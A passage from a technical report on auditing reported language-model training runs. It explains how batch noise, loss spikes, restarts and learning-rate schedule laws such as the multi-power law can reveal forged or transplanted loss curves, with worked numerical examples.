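Such a low score can't be due to chance, but it can result from using the wrong value of s. An honest run would have noise of 0.005 if s were 0.22. That is not far below the 0.285 from the small OpenEuroLLM model, and larger models have less variable losses. Before drawing any conclusion, the auditor should measure s on a sample of the declared data, using the developer's checkpoint if one is provided and a comparable open model otherwise.

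Low noise can have other innocent explanations. Logging the average of every five steps divides the noise by √5, which reduces it from 0.011 to 0.005. The developer may also have balanced the batches. Suppose half of the data is code with an average loss of 1, half is prose with an average loss of 3, and the losses of sequences within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the software draws sequences at random, s is 1.04, and most of the noise comes from the share of code varying from batch to batch. Putting exactly 1,000 sequences of each kind in every batch removes that variation and makes the noise 3.5 times smaller.

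Too much noise is weaker evidence of forgery than too little, because drifting weights, sudden jumps and changes in the data can all add noise to a real curve.

A mid-run change in batch size allows a test that doesn't require s. Marin, an open project, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and increased the batch size from 1,024 sequences to 3,072 and then to 4,096. If nothing else changes at the same time, tripling the original batch size should reduce the noise to 58% of its original size, and quadrupling it should reduce the noise to 50%. A curve forged with the same noise throughout would show neither reduction.

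### How the noise behaves over time

The auditor can also check the residuals for autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each residual and the next. If the batches are independent, this correlation should usually be within 0.06 of zero over 1,000 steps. A clearly positive correlation may mean that the developer smoothed the log or shuffled the data poorly, so that similar documents arrived together.

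In a real run, drifting weights should make the noise less independent over longer stretches. Suppose the auditor averages the residuals in blocks of 100 steps. Independent noise of 0.011 shrinks to 0.0011, but slow drift hardly averages out. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.003, the block averages will vary by about 0.0032. A forger who adds only independent noise to a smooth curve leaves this drift out. But the auditor doesn't know the true trend, and a flexible fitted line will remove much of the drift from the residuals. The test therefore works best when the auditor can measure normal drift from genuine runs.

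The shape of the noise distribution is less informative. Losses on single sequences may be quite skewed, but averaging 2,000 of them gives something close to a normal distribution. If single sequences have a skewness of 2 (a normal distribution has 0), the batch average has a skewness of 2/√2,000, or 0.045. An estimate from 1,000 steps has a typical error of 0.077, so the auditor couldn't tell this noise from normally distributed random numbers. With only 32 sequences per batch, the skewness would be 0.35, and normally distributed noise would look suspicious. Checking the shape can also expose a forger who draws noise from a uniform distribution, which has no tails.

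The size of the noise should change during training. An untrained model's loss is near ln V whatever text the batch contains, so the noise starts very small. It grows as the model learns to predict easy text better than hard text, and later shrinks slowly as the model improves. A forger who adds noise of 0.011 from the first step makes the early part of the curve too noisy. The learning rate also affects how much the weights drift, so the auditor should compare stretches from similar points in the schedule.

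### How much honest runs differ

To compare a suspicious curve with a second run of the same procedure, an auditor needs to know how much two honest runs with different seeds would differ.

At the end of training, the standard deviation of the loss across repeated runs is often a few thousandths. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their 50-million-parameter model with five seeds, and the final validation losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027. It was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text. In that experiment, the largest batches had the most variation, contrary to Ajroldi and colleagues' result. However, a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, and the learning rate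 also rose with the batch size.

Honest runs differ more from each other early in training. Porian and colleagues trained small models with seven seeds each and used the results to set rough standard deviations for the loss. For one dataset they chose 0.05 when the loss was above 7 and 0.002 when it was below 3. For the other, less stable dataset they chose 0.1 at a loss of 6 and 0.01 at a loss of 3. A gap of 0.03 between two curves could therefore be normal near the start of training and very unusual at the end.

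Developers rarely repeat their largest runs to measure this variation. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on noise in benchmark scores, calls training large models with several seeds too expensive and instead estimates noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. An auditor of a very large model will probably have to extrapolate from small ones.

In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model repeatedly and calculated the average gap between pairs of smoothed loss curves over almost the whole curve. The gap was 0.0111 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0162 when only the order of the data changed.

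Batch noise explains only a small part of the 0.0162 gap. Liu and colleagues used 128 sequences per batch, so with s = 0.5 the raw noise would be 0.044. Their smoothing would reduce it to about 0.003, and two curves with independent noise of that size would differ by 0.0035 on average. Most of the gap must therefore come from the different paths the weights took.

When Liu and colleagues kept the initial weights and data order the same, three runs stayed within 0.0018 to 0.0026 of a reference run on average, even though the runs had different learning rates. The researchers had adjusted the size of the weights to compensate for those differences. The gaps are smaller than the 0.0035 expected from independent batches, which suggests that the curves shared many of their small bumps.

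### Bumps from the same batches

Runs should share bumps in their loss curves because how hard a text is to predict depends in large part on the text rather than the model. A table of random serial numbers is hard for any model to predict, so a batch with several such tables should raise the loss in every run that uses it at a similar stage of training.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared the learning curves of individual examples across five runs. The curves for the same example had similar peaks and dips in different runs. A typical example's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in a second run than to 99.93% of other examples' curves in that second run. Some of this agreement arises because the same examples tend to be easy or hard across runs, which also makes a batch's loss predictable.

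Public logs make it possible to test the idea on whole batches. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extends an open family of models called Pythia, and released training logs and shuffled data for ten seeds at each of five model sizes. For the 160-million-parameter model, it also includes three runs that changed only the initial weights and three that changed only the data. Residuals should rise and fall together across runs with the same data, but not across runs with the same initial weights and different data. Runs with different data seeds don't share individual sequences, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences.

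One could test the batch-noise formula on the same logs. Each batch has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so if s is between 0.285 and 0.40, the noise late in training should be between 0.009 and 0.013.

An auditor who has the data order can predict part of the noise, because different models' losses tend to rise and fall on the same batches. The auditor runs a reference model on the batches the developer declared for, say, steps 15,001 to 16,000, records the average loss on each batch, and correlates these averages with the residuals in the developer's log. If the two models' losses on single sequences have a correlation of r, the batch averages also have a correlation of r, whatever the batch size, because averaging shrinks the shared and unshared variation equally.

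If r is 0.9, the reference model predicts r², or 81%, of the variance in the batch noise, and the unexplained noise falls from 0.011 to 0.005. Drift in the weights would lower the correlation somewhat, but over 1,000 steps even a correlation of 0.2 would be about six standard errors above zero. Noise from a random-number generator would show no correlation.

This test doesn't depend on the auditor's estimate of s, and it can expose some transplanted curves. A transplanted curve has genuine noise, but the noise won't match the declared batches if the developer declares a different data order. The test won't help if the developer submits the original run's data order with the curve. A forger can also copy the auditor's method by running a small model on the declared batches and using its losses as the noise.

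A failed test could also result from poor records. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* investigates which version of the dataset best reproduces one published Pythia model's checkpoints, on the suspicion that the model was not trained on the version its developers named. Even careful releases have gaps, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) leaves out one PolyPythias seed because the public release lacked its data indices.

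### What logging and smoothing do to the tests

All of these tests depend on how the software recorded the loss. The table applies to batches of 2,000 sequences with s = 0.5 and independent noise.

| What the log contains | Size of the noise | Correlation between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch, every step | 0.011 | 0 |
| Whole batch, every tenth step | 0.011 | 0 |
| Average of each block of 20 steps | 0.0025 | 0 |
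| Moving average over 100 steps | 0.0011 | 0.99 |
| Exponential smoothing with β = 0.99 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| One of 64 devices, every step | 0.089 | 0 |

Keeping only every tenth value does the least damage. The noise stays the same size, but cutting 1,000 values to 100 raises the typical error in measuring it from about 2% to 7%. The data-order test still works on the remaining steps, but the auditor can't measure correlations between adjacent steps.

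Averaging over blocks is harder to recognise because, like a larger batch, it reduces the noise without making neighbouring values correlated. It also delays the curve. Porian and colleagues' software logged the average of every 20 steps, so they had to shift the training loss by 10 steps to line it up with the validation loss. The shift mattered most early in training, when the loss was falling fast. An auditor running the data-order test would have to average the reference model's losses over the same 20-step blocks.

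Researchers often smooth curves to make them easier to read. Bergsma and colleagues used a moving average over 100 steps, while Liu and colleagues used exponential smoothing with β = 0.99. After exponential smoothing of this strength, 1,000 values give roughly as much information about the size of the noise as 10 independent values. An auditor who knows β can undo the smoothing if the log has enough decimal places, but many published curves are images with no stated β and too little numerical precision.

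Some smoothing methods create patterns that the raw loss doesn't have. Porian and colleagues averaged the loss over a window from 5% before each step to 5% after it. This window covers about 100 steps at step 1,000 and about 1,000 steps at step 10,000, so the noise in the smoothed curve shrinks as training continues even if the real noise is constant. An auditor who mistook the smoothed curve for a raw log could wrongly conclude that the real noise shrank.

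Developers usually divide each batch among many chips. If the software averages the loss over all the chips, the formula applies with the full batch size. If it records the loss from only one of 64 chips, each value is an average over about 31 sequences and the noise is eight times larger. A genuine log could therefore fail the variance test badly because of one line of logging code.

Each device's loss would be more useful than the average alone. All the devices use the same weights at a given step, so their losses differ almost entirely because of the examples they receive. The auditor can divide the standard deviation across the 64 devices by √64 to get the expected noise in the batch average, without assuming a value for s or removing a trend. A forger would have to invent 64 columns of losses whose spread matched the noise in their average. If the auditor knew which examples each device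 received, they could also apply the data-order test to every column.

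## Loss spikes, restarts and recoveries

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, far larger than the ordinary noise between batches. The loss usually falls back within a few steps, but some spikes last for hundreds, and some runs never recover. A forger might add a few spikes for realism, or leave them out to make the run look well managed.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, defines a spike by comparing each loss y with recent values. It takes the median loss m over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and the median distance of the losses from that median (the MAD). The score is

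z = (y − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the noise is normal. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Normal noise would push z above 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, but the family's 7-billion-parameter model had 403 spikes in 1.1 million steps. A forger who adds only normal noise to a smooth curve will therefore get almost no spikes.

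### Why the loss jumps

The loss can jump because an update is too large. Take a single parameter w with the loss ½·a·w², where a measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is a·w, so the basic update rule gives

w_new = (1 − η·a)·w

If η·a exceeds 2, each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1 and a = 25, w goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, and the loss more than doubles at every step. With more parameters, the weights can bounce into a flatter region and settle there. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a two-parameter example in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle, but says it is an open question whether spikes in large runs work this way.

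The optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into updates, can make updates too large by itself. The common optimiser Adam divides each parameter's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of past squared gradients:

v_new = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, shrinks if the gradients stay tiny for a long time. With β₂ = 0.999, 2,000 steps of near-zero gradients reduce v to 14% of its old value, so the updates are 2.7 times too large when normal gradients return. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this decay before each of seven spikes in a small model. Lowering β₂, which makes the average react faster, reduced the spikes.

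Some spikes begin when values inside the model grow too large. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a test in which the scores that determine how strongly tokens influence one another passed 1,000. Scores that high often lead to spikes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links its spikes to extreme values in the model's expert layers, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks.

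Large numbers also cause rounding errors. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 300 to every score should leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But near 300, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become 302 and 300 instead of 301.2 and 300.2. This doubles the gap and makes the first token 7.4 times as likely as the second, up from 2.7 times. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that lower precision in the output layer made small models fail sooner, while 32-bit precision kept them stable for as long as the tests ran. In the runs that failed, the loss looked normal for most of training, then rose and did not come back down.

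Unusual data can also trigger a spike, but data alone doesn't account for spikes. When Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered spikes, new spikes appeared later. The 3.7-billion- and 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models were trained on the same batches at every step, yet one had 225 spikes in its final curve and the other had 30. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular data combined with a particular optimiser state. An auditor with the data can therefore predict many of a curve's ordinary bumps, but not where it should spike.

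### Spikes in published runs

Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 loss spikes during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts of Meta's OPT-175B over two months, and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Meta also released the full logbook.

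Training loss spiked more in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model than in the project's 8-billion-parameter model, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. Marin tried limiting the gradients, skipping outsized updates and changing the optimiser, but none of these worked for long. The team then changed the model's attention layers to limit their internal values. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

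K2-Horizon has the most detailed record. Its developers often responded to a spike by reloading a checkpoint and discarding the steps after it (an "abandoned branch" in the table). A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final curve | Spikes on abandoned branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
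| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Other large runs have had no spikes. Kimi K2's developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens and published an unsmoothed loss curve covering every step except the very beginning. The curve has no visible spikes. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that a run of 13.36 trillion tokens never needed a rollback. An auditor should therefore not treat a curve without spikes as suspicious.

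Spike timing is not much more informative. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout the run, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The other K2-Horizon runs kept the learning rate at its peak, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. The developers suspect the constant learning rate explains the difference, but they did not test this.

### Does the gradient norm agree?

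The software calculates the loss and gradient before it updates the weights, so an unusually hard batch can make the loss and the gradient norm jump in the same row of the log. If an oversized update damages the weights, the damage can't affect the logged loss until the next row. Marin found that unusually large updates always came before its loss spikes, and that the gradient norm jumped in between.

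Loss spikes usually come with only a short warning, so a spike without a long build-up can still be genuine. K2-Horizon's developers tested whether the gradient norm predicted spikes in the 375B model, and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In the first phase, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no predictive value.

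A large spike in the loss is harder to explain if the gradient norm stays flat. A forger may have invented the two columns separately, but logging choices can produce the same pattern. Many developers clip the gradient norm, which means they limit its size. If the software records the norm after clipping, no logged value can exceed the limit. K2-Horizon, whose limit was 1.0, logged the norm before clipping. Marin tightened its limit to 0.2, which was also its typical norm, so a log made after clipping would have been almost flat during a spike. An auditor can recognise such a log because many of its values equal the limit exactly.

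The software may also record loss and gradient norm at different intervals. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the 375B model's final curve lasted four steps or fewer. If the software records the norm only every tenth step, it will miss a four-step spike 60% of the time. Once the auditor has ruled out clipping and gaps in the log, a mismatch between loss and gradient norm is one of the better signs of an invented spike.

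### Does the recovery look real?

Genuine recoveries vary too much for their shape to be a strong test. One spike in the 375B model lasted a single step, with a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes spikes in a biology model after which the loss returned to its earlier path within a few steps, without intervention. The model's validation loss was about the same before and after the spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps from which the loss did not recover on its own.

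The 375B model also had a much longer spike, which began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and had not returned to normal when the developers stopped that branch at step 84,547.

If a long loss spike in a log ends in a single step, someone probably reloaded a checkpoint, because ordinary updates normally repair the weights more gradually. The developer's restart records should then include a reload at that step.

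### Does the restart add up?

After the long spike, the 375B run resumed at step 82,001. A complete log therefore contains steps 82,001 to 84,547 twice, but the final curve contains only the second version, so the spike does not appear in it.

The repeated steps allow a strong test. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, so if they also read the same batch at step 82,001, their losses at that step should agree almost to the last digit. The losses will then drift apart as rounding differences grow, but batches that were hard the first time should mostly be hard again. A forger who draws fresh random noise for the repeated steps will fail this test. An honest developer who skipped batches, as PaLM's engineers did, will also fail it, but should be able to say which batches they skipped.

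The restart should also begin just after a saved checkpoint. K2-Horizon's developers saved one about every 250 steps, and the restarts they describe began from multiples of 250, such as steps 82,000, 196,000 and 199,500, so a restart from step 82,137 would need an explanation.

An auditor who has the checkpoints may be able to reproduce a spike. Near step 199,555, the 375B model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Six of ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. Reproducing a spike is therefore good evidence that it was real, but failing to reproduce it proves little, especially from a different checkpoint.

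Hardware fails, so a long run on many chips with no restarts would be stranger than one with no spikes. Even in its calmer later stage, the 375B model's training restarted 30 times in 57,000 steps. But a lack of restarts is strange only if the log is complete. Some software overwrites repeated steps, and a crash can erase the last few rows before the software saves them, so an unbroken sequence of steps or a short gap can have an innocent explanation.

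Abandoned branches also matter when the auditor compares the logs with the time the chips were busy, because the final curve leaves out time spent on discarded steps. A developer who wants to hide other training could claim that the time it took went to abandoned branches, so the auditor should ask for the logs of those branches too.

### Does a change of data show?

When a developer changes the training data, the loss often jumps to a new level because the new text is easier or harder to predict. The 375B model's loss changed as follows between training stages, based on averages over 100 to 2,000 steps on each side of the boundary.

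| Boundary | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| First to second phase of pretraining | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Pretraining to later training | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Later training, stage 1 to 2 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Later training, stage 2 to 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Later training, stage 3 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The new data may not explain all of these changes. At the first boundary, the developers also reset the optimiser and restarted the learning rate from near zero. At the next three, they gave the model longer stretches of text. The last two boundaries are barely visible, so a missing jump is weak evidence that a declared change did not happen. InfiX-V1's developers changed the data mixture gradually, partly to avoid abrupt shifts.

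When a training run switches datasets, an auditor with samples of both can predict the change in loss more precisely by testing a reference model on each. If the reference model's loss is 0.2 higher on the new data, but the developer's curve continues smoothly through an abrupt switch, the auditor has good reason to question the curve or the description of the data.

A jump in a loss curve can have an innocent cause even when no change was declared. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the team had not changed the data mixture. The validation loss remained stable, which suggested that the model was fine and the training text had changed. The team blamed a poor shuffling method that had grouped related documents. They restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the shift disappeared.

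### Copied spikes

A forger can include a realistic spike without understanding spikes. K2-Horizon's developers published the logs for all training stages and model sizes, so a forger can copy the loss and gradient norm from a genuine spike into an invented curve. The two measurements will then agree, and the recovery will have a natural shape.

To check whether a spike was copied, the auditor can search public logs for it. But genuine spikes from unrelated runs will also correlate strongly if they rise sharply and fade slowly. Only a match in the small fluctuations around that shape suggests copying, and a forger can replace those fluctuations with new noise.

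A copied spike must also fit the rest of the forged record. Suppose the original run clipped its gradients at 1.0, but the forger declares a limit of 0.2. If the log records gradients after clipping, any copied values above 0.2 contradict the declared limit. If the original spike ended in a rollback, the forger must invent a checkpoint, a repeated stretch of steps and the chip time those steps used.

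## How the learning-rate schedule shapes the curve

Lowering the learning rate during training makes the loss fall faster than it otherwise would. Recent formulas predict this extra drop closely enough that an auditor can check a loss curve against the developer's declared schedule.

### The common schedules

Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak. The small early updates limit the instability that large gradients cause in an untrained model. After the warmup, the simplest choice is to keep the rate constant.

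A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a wave, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) sets out. If t counts the steps since warmup and T is the number of steps after warmup, the rate is

η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. It often ends at a tenth of its peak.

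A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, then lowers it quickly. According to *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), the constant phase can take up to 80% of training.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares loss curves under warmup-stable-decay (WSD) and cosine schedules. Under WSD, the loss starts to drop much faster as soon as the learning rate begins to fall, whereas under cosine the improvement slows near the end and the curve flattens.

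### Why lowering the rate lowers the loss

The one-parameter loss ½·a·w², which shows how an oversized update can cause a spike, also shows why a lower rate helps. The true gradient is a·w, but each batch gives a slightly different answer, so the software uses a·w + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². The update becomes

w_new = (1 − η·a)·w − η·ε

Without noise, w would settle at zero. With noise, every batch knocks it off again, and it ends up jittering around zero with some variance V. Once the jitter is steady, V must be the same before and after an update:

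V = (1 − η·a)²·V + η²·σ²

For small η·a, the solution is V ≈ η·σ²/(2a). The average loss is ½·a·V, or about ¼·η·σ². With σ² = 1, the jitter adds about 0.025 to the loss at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01.

Qiu and colleagues derived the same result for many parameters:

expected loss ≈ F(τ) + ¼ · η · Tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, and its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the noise variances over all parameters. F is the loss that training would reach without noise. It depends on τ, the sum of the learning rates so far, because ten steps at 0.001 move the weights about as far as one step at 0.01. Lowering the rate slows the decrease in F but also shrinks the noise term, and in the short run the second effect is larger.

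*ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes the same effect geometrically, with the weights travelling along a river at the bottom of a steep valley. At a high learning rate, they bounce between the valley walls, which keeps the loss high even as they move downstream. Lowering the rate lets them sink to the river, and the loss falls to reflect their progress downstream.

The noisy quadratic model uses rough approximations, but it worked well on real networks. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images split into tokens. They started with the loss under a constant learning rate and predicted the loss under other schedules from the change in η and the measured gradient noise. The theory gives a coefficient of 0.25, and a single fitted value of 0.21 matched the curves across schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

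An auditor with only a log can't use this version directly, because measuring Tr(Σ) requires the model's weights. The auditor can instead fit the schedule's effect from loss curves alone.

### The multi-power law

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a law that describes the loss at every step with two ingredients, the sum of the learning rates so far and a measure of how much the rate has come down. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, kept both ingredients but changed how the second one works:

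L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

L₀ is the loss the model would approach with endless training. S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, and S₁ is the sum from the end of warmup to step t. The first two terms add up to roughly the loss of a constant-rate run with the same summed learning rate.

LD(t) is the extra reduction from lowering the rate. It adds up a contribution from every step k at which the rate fell:

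LD(t) = B · Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) · G(x_k)

G(x) = 1 − (C·x + 1)^(−β), with x_k = η_k^(−γ) · S_k

The bracket is the size of the learning-rate cut at step k, so a cut twice as large eventually lowers the loss twice as much. G is the share of that reduction that has happened by step t. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 as S_k, the sum of the learning rates since the cut, grows.

G is needed because the loss responds gradually to a cut in the learning rate. Luo and colleagues trained a model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, then abruptly cut the rate to 0.00009. The model's loss advantage over a constant-rate run, compared at the same summed learning rate, rose gradually to about 0.09 and levelled off. An exponential curve, which the law of Tissue and colleagues implies for a single cut, rose too fast and levelled off too early.

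To test the law, Luo and colleagues fitted its seven parameters on three runs per model size: one constant, one cosine, and one with a single cut to 30% of the peak. They then predicted runs they had not used for the fit, including two WSD schedules, single cuts of other sizes, and constant and cosine runs three times as long.

| Model and formula | Average error in the loss | Worst error, as a share of the loss |
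|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters, full law | 0.0039 | 0.40% |
| 100 million, full law | 0.0038 | 0.58% |
| 400 million, full law | 0.0053 | 0.70% |
| 25 million, without LD(t) | 0.0378 | 2.41% |

The law's accuracy comes mostly from the reduction term, which depends on how the learning rate falls. Dropping this term makes the average error almost ten times larger. The full law is still less precise than a repeat run. The final losses of three runs of the 25-million-parameter model with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.0007.

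### A worked example

For the 400-million-parameter model, Luo and colleagues published fitted values of L₀ = 2.52, A = 0.66, α = 0.42, B = 614.3, C = 0.16, β = 0.88 and γ = 0.56. The peak learning rate is 0.0003, and warmup takes 2,160 of the run's 24,000 steps.

Start with a constant rate. The warmup contributes half of 2,160 × 0.0003, or 0.324. The other 21,840 steps contribute 6.552, for a total of 6.876. The rate never falls, so LD is zero, and the final loss is

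2.52 + 0.66 × 6.876^(−0.42) = 2.814

If the developer instead holds the learning rate at its peak until step 20,000 and then lowers it in a straight line to 0.00003, the summed learning rate is smaller, at 6.336, and the first two terms give a slightly higher loss of 2.824. Lowering the rate by 0.00027 can reduce the loss by at most 614.3 × 0.00027 = 0.166, but the run ends before the cuts have their full effect. The first cuts have had 88% of their effect by then, while a cut made 400 steps before the end has had only 36%. The average is 68%, so LD is 0.113 and the final loss is 2.711.

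A forger who knows that the loss should be 3.137 at step 5,000 and 2.711 at the end might join the two points with a plain power law in the number of steps, using the same exponent of 0.42.

| Step | Constant rate | Decay from step 20,000 | Forged power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.137 | 3.137 | 3.137 |
| 10,000 | 2.957 | 2.957 | 2.914 |
| 20,000 | 2.838 | 2.838 | 2.747 |
| 22,000 | 2.825 | 2.773 | 2.728 |
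| 24,000 | 2.814 | 2.711 | 2.711 |

The forged curve starts and ends at the right values but is 0.091 too low when the decay begins. Over the last 4,000 steps it falls by 0.036, whereas the real loss would fall by 0.127. With Luo and colleagues' batch size of 128 sequences, averaging the loss over 100 steps would leave batch noise of a few thousandths, so a gap of 0.091 would be easy to see.

A forger can easily make the middle of a loss curve too low by taking its values from a scaling law. The best-known scaling laws describe the final losses of finished runs, after the learning rate has been lowered. Such a law therefore gives the loss of a shorter, finished run, which is too low for a run still at its peak learning rate.

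A forger who stops a genuine run early and fills in the rest by repeating recent losses will miss the later drop in loss. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, where training ends at step 20,000, the filled-in curve stays near 2.838.

### Testing a submitted curve

The auditor compares the submitted loss with the loss the law predicts under the declared schedule. Fitting all seven parameters to the submitted curve makes this test too easy for a forger to pass. If the curve has no late drop, the fit can produce a small B, and the remaining errors may look harmless.

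It is better to fit the law on reference runs first. The auditor trains two or three models of similar design on similar data, or borrows logs from an open project, and keeps the resulting values of B, C, α, β and γ. For the submitted curve, only L₀, A and a new factor κ are free:

L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − κ·LD(t)

A genuine curve should give a κ near 1, while the forged power-law curve in the example gives a κ below 0.2. Smaller departures from 1 can come from the law's own errors. An error of 0.70% at a loss of 2.7 is about 0.019, and because LD is only 0.113 at the end of the run, this could move κ by roughly 0.17. A κ of 0.85 is therefore little evidence of fabrication.

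The residuals may be more informative than κ. If the loss bends at step 18,000 but the declared decay starts at step 20,000, the difference between the curve and the prediction will have a hump between those steps. In the forged example, the difference grows until step 20,000, then abruptly starts shrinking and falls to zero. Batch noise cannot produce a shape that follows the schedule like this.

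But the auditor should set the threshold for the residuals using the law's errors on genuine runs that were left out of the fit, not batch noise alone. The law is wrong by a few thousandths on genuine runs, and these errors persist for thousands of steps. A test based only on batch noise would therefore flag nearly every genuine curve, much as the variance test flagged every genuine Stroop dataset.

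For a schedule with a linear final decay, Luo and colleagues found that the earlier law of Tissue and colleagues fits the loss well while the learning rate is constant, but predicts a curve that bends the wrong way during the decay. An auditor using that law would find structure in the residuals of a genuine run.

The test can detect some curves transplanted from runs with a different schedule. With the same parameters, a 24,000-step cosine run would have a loss of about 2.76 at step 20,000 and 2.74 at the end. If a developer submitted that log as a WSD run, the loss would be 0.07 too low before the decay and 0.03 too high after it. The test would not detect a log transplanted from a run with the declared schedule.

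A declared cosine schedule gives the auditor less evidence to check. It lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so there is no single step at which the loss curve must bend, and a smooth fabricated curve is more likely to resemble a real one.

### How far the formulas extend

Reference runs can use a different schedule from the declared one. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a similar law to WSD curves and used it to predict cosine curves, then did the reverse. For models with 50 and 100 million parameters, the average errors were between 0.23% and 0.72%. Luo and colleagues' law also predicted curves for schedules in which the rate rose and fell repeatedly, although they had derived it for rates that only fall.

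*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) fitted a related law on cosine and WSD schedules and tested it on a cyclic one. The test averaged 200 runs on a synthetic problem, so it supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports an auditor's use of the law on a single noisy log.

The largest extension so far comes from Meta. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, started from the theory of convex optimisation, which covers loss functions shaped like a simple bowl. They found that, for large enough models trained in a consistent way, the loss above a fixed floor is proportional to

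a + 1/(S(x) + q) + r·s(x)

where x is the fraction of the run completed, s(x) is the learning rate as a share of its peak, S(x) is the sum of s up to that point, and a, q and r are fitted. As in the noisy quadratic model, one part shrinks as the summed learning rate grows and another is proportional to the current rate.

Bu and colleagues also forecast the loss of Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, MAI-Base-2. They fitted the shape of the curve on much smaller models in the same family and on the first 3 of the large run's 95 available checkpoints, and used Microsoft's published scaling law for the final loss. The forecast was off by 0.34% on average and never by more than 0.68%, about the same as Luo and colleagues' errors on models thousands of times smaller. It relied on the finding that suitably trained models of different sizes follow the same curve once rescaled, provided they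 share the same schedule shape and ratio of training data to parameters. An auditor can therefore use small reference runs to check a very large model, but only if the developer trained a comparable family.

### Where the test fails

Changes in the training data are the most serious problem, because they often come late. Luo and colleagues assumed that every batch is a fresh sample from the same source. If the developer switches to cleaner or easier text just as the learning rate begins to fall, both changes lower the loss, and the estimate of κ will be too high. The auditor would first have to use a reference model to estimate the effect of the new data and subtract it.

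In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model and placed their preferred data at the end of the second phase. Over the final 29 billion tokens, they held the learning rate constant instead of continuing to lower it, and averaged six checkpoints to produce the final model. Averaging can cancel some of the jitter that a falling rate would otherwise remove, but it happens outside training, so any gain from it doesn't appear in the logged training loss.

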